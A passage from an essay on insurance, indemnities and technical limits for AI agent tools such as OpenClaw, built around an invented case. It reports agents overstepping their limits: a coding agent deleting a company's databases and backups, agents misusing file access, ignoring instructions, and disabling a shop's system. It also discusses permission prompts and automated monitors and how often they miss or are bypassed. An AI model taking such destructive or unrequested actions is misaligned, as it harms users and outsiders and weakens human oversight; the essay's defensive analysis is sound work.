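Cyber insurance may help the shop recover its own losses without suing anyone. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that these policies commonly pay for business interruption, and that insurers have mostly clarified how they apply to AI instead of adding exclusions. Cases with no conventional attacker are harder, because some insurers may not treat a costly decision by an agent that was working as designed as a cyber event. That could matter more to the woman than to the shop, since she gave the agent access to her files and the shop never gave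 it permission to disable anything.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. The backups were lost too, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* uses the incident to examine which policy should cover a loss that involved no attack, malware or ransom demand.

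New insurance products fill some of the gaps. The insurer HSB announced liability cover for small businesses that use AI, subject to regulators' approval. It lists bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, but not purely financial loss, which may be all the shop has suffered. Testudo's planned policy includes other people's financial losses from AI errors, but the company said it would not yet insure AI developers, vendors or firms that customise models for their own applications.

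Insurance can also be tied to testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines a safety standard, independent audits and insurance priced according to how safe the agent is, as Fortune (2025) reported. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, obtained cover after 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. A hosting company could do the same by keeping all its customers on one fixed version with one set of permissions. This would be much harder for a free tool that changes every few days and that each user configures differently, and a volunteer developer is unlikely to pay for the audit.

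Insurance is still hard to price, even for commercial agents. The actuary Li, whose article *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* discusses OpenClaw, cites sparse records of what agents did and behaviour that varies between runs. Insurers also worry that one faulty model could cause losses for many customers at once.

In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) propose compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, similar to car insurance. They argue that it would guarantee victims some money, and that premiums tied to safety standards would reward careful developers. For agent tools, the requirement would be easiest to impose on paid hosts. A rule covering everyone who publishes code would bring back the volunteer problem, because the cheapest way to comply would be not to publish.

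### Indemnities and compensation funds

An indemnity changes who finally pays but does not normally affect the victim's rights. If the hosting company had promised to indemnify the developer for claims involving its customers, the company would also bear the developer's $10,000, bringing its share of the shop's loss to $24,000.

An indemnity from the user works in the opposite direction. If the woman had agreed to cover the hosting company's losses and a court enforced the term, she would owe $30,000 of the shop's $40,000 even though she was only 40 percent at fault. The company would probably collect little of it, because an indemnity is worth no more than the person who gives it can pay. This is another reason to prefer one from a business with insurance.

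A no-fault fund would compensate people for at least some losses without settling who was to blame. The United States set one up for childhood vaccines in the 1980s, after lawsuits had led several manufacturers to leave the market. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the compensation. Claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless or the vaccine defective.

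A fund for agent accidents could collect a small levy on paid access to AI models or on hosting fees, although it could not tax a free download. A levy of $1 a year on a million accounts would cover 25 losses the size of the shop's. The shop could claim without finding the user or proving a defect, even if the developer was a volunteer. But people who run free models on their own computers would contribute nothing, even though their agents would also cause accidents.

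The fund would also need firm rules on what it covers. A claim for lost bookings is easier to exaggerate than a vaccine injury, which doctors can examine. If the fund paid for purely financial losses without a cap, a single outage could empty it. And if every host paid the same levy, a careless one would save money by leaving the safeguards off. The fund could prevent this by charging riskier services more or by recovering its payments from grossly negligent companies.

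## Replace the notice with limits that work

Insurance and indemnities determine who pays after an accident. A developer or distributor who wants to prevent accidents can either keep novices out, which would make the expert-only claim true, or make the tool safe enough for them. A notice does neither, because many people don't read it and those who do can still use the tool.

### How often people read terms

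Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of them read only a small part of it. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that displaying the licence more prominently hardly helps, and that the few people who read it were just as likely to buy the software whatever it said.

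The timing of a notice makes some difference to how many people open it. Ofcom's *The T&Cs lie over half of people tell* (2024) describes an experiment by the British communications regulator on a simulated social media site. Only 3 percent of participants opened the site's rules when the link appeared at sign-up, compared with 7 to 9 percent when a prompt appeared while they were scrolling. The prompts had no clear effect on behaviour, and Ofcom suggests reminding people of a rule at the moment they might break it.

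These studies counted clicks on a link. An expert-only notice that fills the setup screen will get more attention than a link, but users still see it long before the agent deletes anything.

### How often users approve what an agent asks

Approval prompts come at a better moment, but people soon stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the programming agent's permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one ordinary prompt in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

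An automated check, in which an AI model reviews each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers stopped only six that the check had missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it was making the check its default. The testers also risked none of their own files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions. The company still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes.

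Many software professionals don't claim to read an agent's permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 professionals and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 percent said they approved by default, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. Even careful review may not be enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), the 36 participants ran tests and inspected the agent's output but missed hidden defects. They were about equally confident on tasks where they caught many defects and tasks where they caught few.

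*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the study closest to the situation of the woman in the invented case. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided on each action separately approved 40 percent of those seven, and 12 of 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet.

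Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Novices therefore still need good defaults, even when they can write their own rules.

Yan's participants refused far more often than Anthropic's testers. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but one plausible reason is that Yan's participants saw at most 18 requests, all in everyday language. Developers who want prompts to work should use them rarely and state the consequence of approving each request.

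### Labels compared with gates

A label tells people whether they should use a product, but it doesn't stop them from getting it before someone has checked that they qualify. The United States requires such a check for its more dangerous pesticides, known as restricted-use pesticides. Federal rules reproduced by CustomsMobile make it unlawful to supply or use one outside the certification system. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the standards, and state, territorial and tribal authorities certify the users. There are about one million certified users, according to J. J. Keller's *Pesticide applicator certification*.

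| | Who checks competence | What stops an unqualified person | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted-use pesticide | A public authority certifies the user | Supplying or using it outside the rules is illegal | Training, exams, record-keeping and inspections |
| Prescription drug | A licensing board approves the doctor, who assesses the patient | The pharmacist must refuse to supply it without a prescription | Medical appointments and the licensing system |
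| Expert-only notice | Users judge themselves | Nothing | Almost none before an accident |

Access restrictions also have gaps. People without a certificate may apply restricted pesticides under a certified person's direct supervision, although J. J. Keller adds that they need yearly safety training. In states without an approved certification plan, where the federal government runs certification, it cannot require private applicators, typically farmers, to take an exam (OpenJurist's *7 USC 136i*). Even with these exceptions, someone other than the user is responsible for checking.

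The prescription system is the better model for a hosting company because it does not require patients to become experts. But having a qualified person choose each customer's permissions would cost far more than a one-click installation.

No authority certifies users of agent tools, and no one screens the people who download openly published code. A licence that excludes novices is not open source. Developers therefore have to rely mostly on limits that work regardless of who the user is.

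### Where each limit operates

Anyone can copy an open-source agent and remove a safeguard from its code. A limit is harder to remove if a bank, an operating system or a hosting company enforces it from outside the agent.

| Limit | Who can enforce it | What happens in a changed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive defaults | Developer or host | Lost, unless the host or operating system also imposes them |
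| Separate accounts | Operating system and account providers | Still works while the agent has no other login |
| Spending caps | Model provider or card issuer | Still works |
| Reversible actions | Operating system, cloud storage or host | Works if the agent cannot delete the saved copies |
| Confirmation of irreversible actions | Agent tool, host or bank | Lost, unless the host or bank also asks |
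| Competence check | Agent tool or host | Lost, unless the host requires it |
| Terms for hosting companies | Developer, by contract | Binds only companies that signed |

### Limit what the agent can reach

According to *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), OpenClaw users decide at installation, not during a task, which files, accounts and networks the agent can reach. Restrictive defaults therefore protect people who never return to the settings. A cautious default might let the agent change files in only one folder and read websites but not submit forms. OpenClaw's own defaults are looser and can let the agent run commands without asking.

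Experts need a quick way to loosen such limits. OpenClaw puts "dangerous" or "dangerously" in the names of some risky settings. Someone who changes a setting with such a name has made a deliberate choice, which is better evidence of informed consent than a click during installation.

Restrictions can fail because the agent finds another route. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of programming agents misusing access to files. In 77 of them, rules on the agent's built-in file tools did not cover commands it sent to the operating system. A sandbox can close that route, but 41 reports involved sandboxes that blocked legitimate work or left the files inside unprotected. People switch off a sandbox that interrupts ordinary tasks too often, so a developer should test the default on everyday jobs before release.

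Separate accounts keep the agent away from real mail, money and files. NVIDIA told visitors at its event never to connect real accounts, but a distributor could build in that separation by creating a new computer account and email address during installation. Moving the agent to a separate account later is harder. Zheng and colleagues built a security add-on for OpenClaw that would not move the agent to a new computer account, because the move would have shut the agent down.

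An agent with a separate, empty mailbox cannot sort a user's email, so users will be tempted to connect their real one. Sharing a single folder or calendar is a reasonable compromise. Separate accounts also do little to protect outsiders, as Shambaugh's experience showed.

Spending caps prevent a runaway bill. Zheng and colleagues recommend prepaid credit for the AI model, because the service stops when the balance reaches zero. A prepaid card could limit purchases in the same way. But a cap still allows small unwanted payments, such as the $25 airport lounge pass that 11 of 34 people in one of Yan's groups approved. A cap also doesn't stop an agent from making promises, as the Davos sponsorship showed.

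### Make actions reversible and confirm the rest

Undo protects users even when they approve something by mistake. In 40 percent of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the files, some or all of the files were permanently lost. People may be more likely to report serious losses, so the true share could be lower.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded 99 percent of the time, as often as before, and interrupted the user less.

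YoloFS runs on Linux, so most home users would need something simpler, such as cloud storage that keeps old versions. The host in the invented case could save a copy of the woman's files before each job. It should keep the copies for weeks, because some people notice a loss late. It should also store them where the agent cannot delete them. PocketOS, for example, lost its backups along with its databases.

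Restoring a saved copy can't undo a sent message or a leaked password, so the agent should ask before taking actions that can't be reversed. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists payments, deletion, password handling, permission changes and outside messages as actions that need an explicit rule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents took through its developer service were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would ask for approval about eight times. A personal assistant would probably ask more often because much of its work is sending messages, whereas nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample were software engineering.

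Salerno and colleagues recommend showing users whether they can reverse an action, and not treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. A developer who follows that advice would leave out the "don't ask again" button for permanent deletion.

The program has to block the action until the user answers, because telling the agent in a chat message to ask first is much weaker. Zhong and colleagues found 38 reports in which a model ignored an instruction and 28 in which the instruction had dropped out of its working memory, as happened to Summer Yue. The program also has to ask early, since *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) warns that users may get control back only after consequential actions have begun.

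Confirmation can also protect the shop. Anthropic's automated check treats everything as external unless the user has listed it as trusted, so it does not need to work out who owns a system. Its rules also block changes to shared resources that the agent did not create. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. A similar rule could have stopped the agent before it disabled the shop's system, though the check would miss some cases and an inattentive user might still approve the action.

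### Test competence before opening dangerous settings

A developer who wants to reserve some of an agent's powers for experts could require a short practical test before unlocking them. The user might have to restore a deleted file, stop a running agent and identify which folders it can change. The test would take a few minutes and reveal more about the user's skill than a question about command lines. It would prevent people from granting full access without knowing how to stop the agent or recover from a mistake.

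Zheng and colleagues offer some evidence that novices can learn such tasks. They asked ten people without technical backgrounds to scan an OpenClaw installation with their add-on and fix the problems it found. Six fixed every problem, and four fixed some. All six were among the seven who said they had a basic understanding of the instructions. On average, participants rated their own risk awareness slightly lower afterward, and some said the exercise had exposed gaps in their knowledge. The study was small and had no comparison group, but it suggests a practical test can correct overconfidence.

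Someone will post the answers to such a test, and a user might ask the agent to take it for her. Yue would surely have passed, and she still lost email. A test should therefore supplement backups and confirmation.

### Bind the hosting companies

A hosting company can enforce limits that a developer of free code cannot, because it controls the installation and knows its customers. A contract that requires a host to show the warning could also require it to keep backups, leave confirmations on and report accidents, in return for the use of the project's name and logo.

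This would prevent a company from removing the safeguards and selling the tool to beginners under the project's name. It would not stop a company that uses another name, but that company risks being liable as the tool's manufacturer. A small foundation may also be unable to inspect the hosts that sign.

### What to do as the audience widens

A developer should decide in advance what evidence would end the expert-only phase, such as a certain share of novices among its users or several reports of the same accident. Otherwise the developer can easily put off each change until after the next release.

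Companies can measure a tool's audience at scale. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to rate users from novice to expert in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, with a tool designed to protect their privacy. The ratings were based on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and who corrected whom. The model could also infer the user's occupation in about 70 percent of sessions.

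These ratings measure knowledge of the task, so an accountant could count as an expert without understanding file permissions. A developer judging an expert-only notice would need other evidence, such as whether users know what access they have granted.

The developer of a free tool that runs on users' own computers usually cannot see their sessions, and collecting session data could weaken the developer's claim to be a non-commercial supplier in the EU. An optional setup question, beginners' posts in support channels and figures from hosting companies would be less precise than session data but easier to justify.

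If the evidence shows that novices are using the tool, the developer should change the defaults first, because that protects even people who read nothing. A sudden change can break an expert's working setup, so the developer should take care with existing users. When Anthropic made its automated check the default, it left pinned settings alone and told people who had chosen another default that they might be asked once whether to switch. An agent tool could apply new limits automatically to anyone who had never changed the old ones.

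The notice should change in the same release to describe the accidents that have happened and tell users how to avoid them, for instance by backing up a folder before asking the agent to tidy it. The agent should also send the new notice to existing users, with a button that turns on the safer settings. Doing so may satisfy a legal duty to warn users after release.

The marketing has to match who can safely use the agent. *Who is OpenClaw for?* quotes the comment above OpenClaw's one-line installer: "Works everywhere. Installs everything. You're welcome." If a developer wants parents to let an agent watch their inbox, it should make the agent safe for parents. Until it can, it should drop the example and ask hosts that use its name to do the same.

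### The objection from capable users

Skilled users may find these limits insulting, and they can switch to a copy without them. There is good evidence that people bypass safeguards that slow them down. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 62 percent of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about commands. A developer who added a permission prompt after every accident could easily make the tool less safe.

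These figures are an argument against constant prompts, but prompts are only one kind of limit. A backup or a spending cap doesn't interrupt users unless something goes wrong. Anthropic found that experienced users also supervise differently. They approved everything automatically in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for newer users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. A good expert mode would therefore have fewer prompts, a clear view of what the agent is doing and a reliable stop button.

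Most experts would have little reason to maintain their own copy of the code if they could turn off a default in one step. Some will still switch to their own copy, and the developer cannot prevent it. The larger danger is that a company will package an unrestricted copy for beginners. The developer can reduce that danger by making the official version easy to install and pleasant to use, so that beginners have no reason to look elsewhere.

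The objection is strongest against limits that nobody can turn off. A security researcher may need an agent to delete files on a disposable machine without asking, and a compulsory test would waste her time. The developer should let her disable the protections for her own files. The case for keeping a confirmation step is stronger when the agent is about to change other people's systems, because her expertise doesn't mean they have consented.
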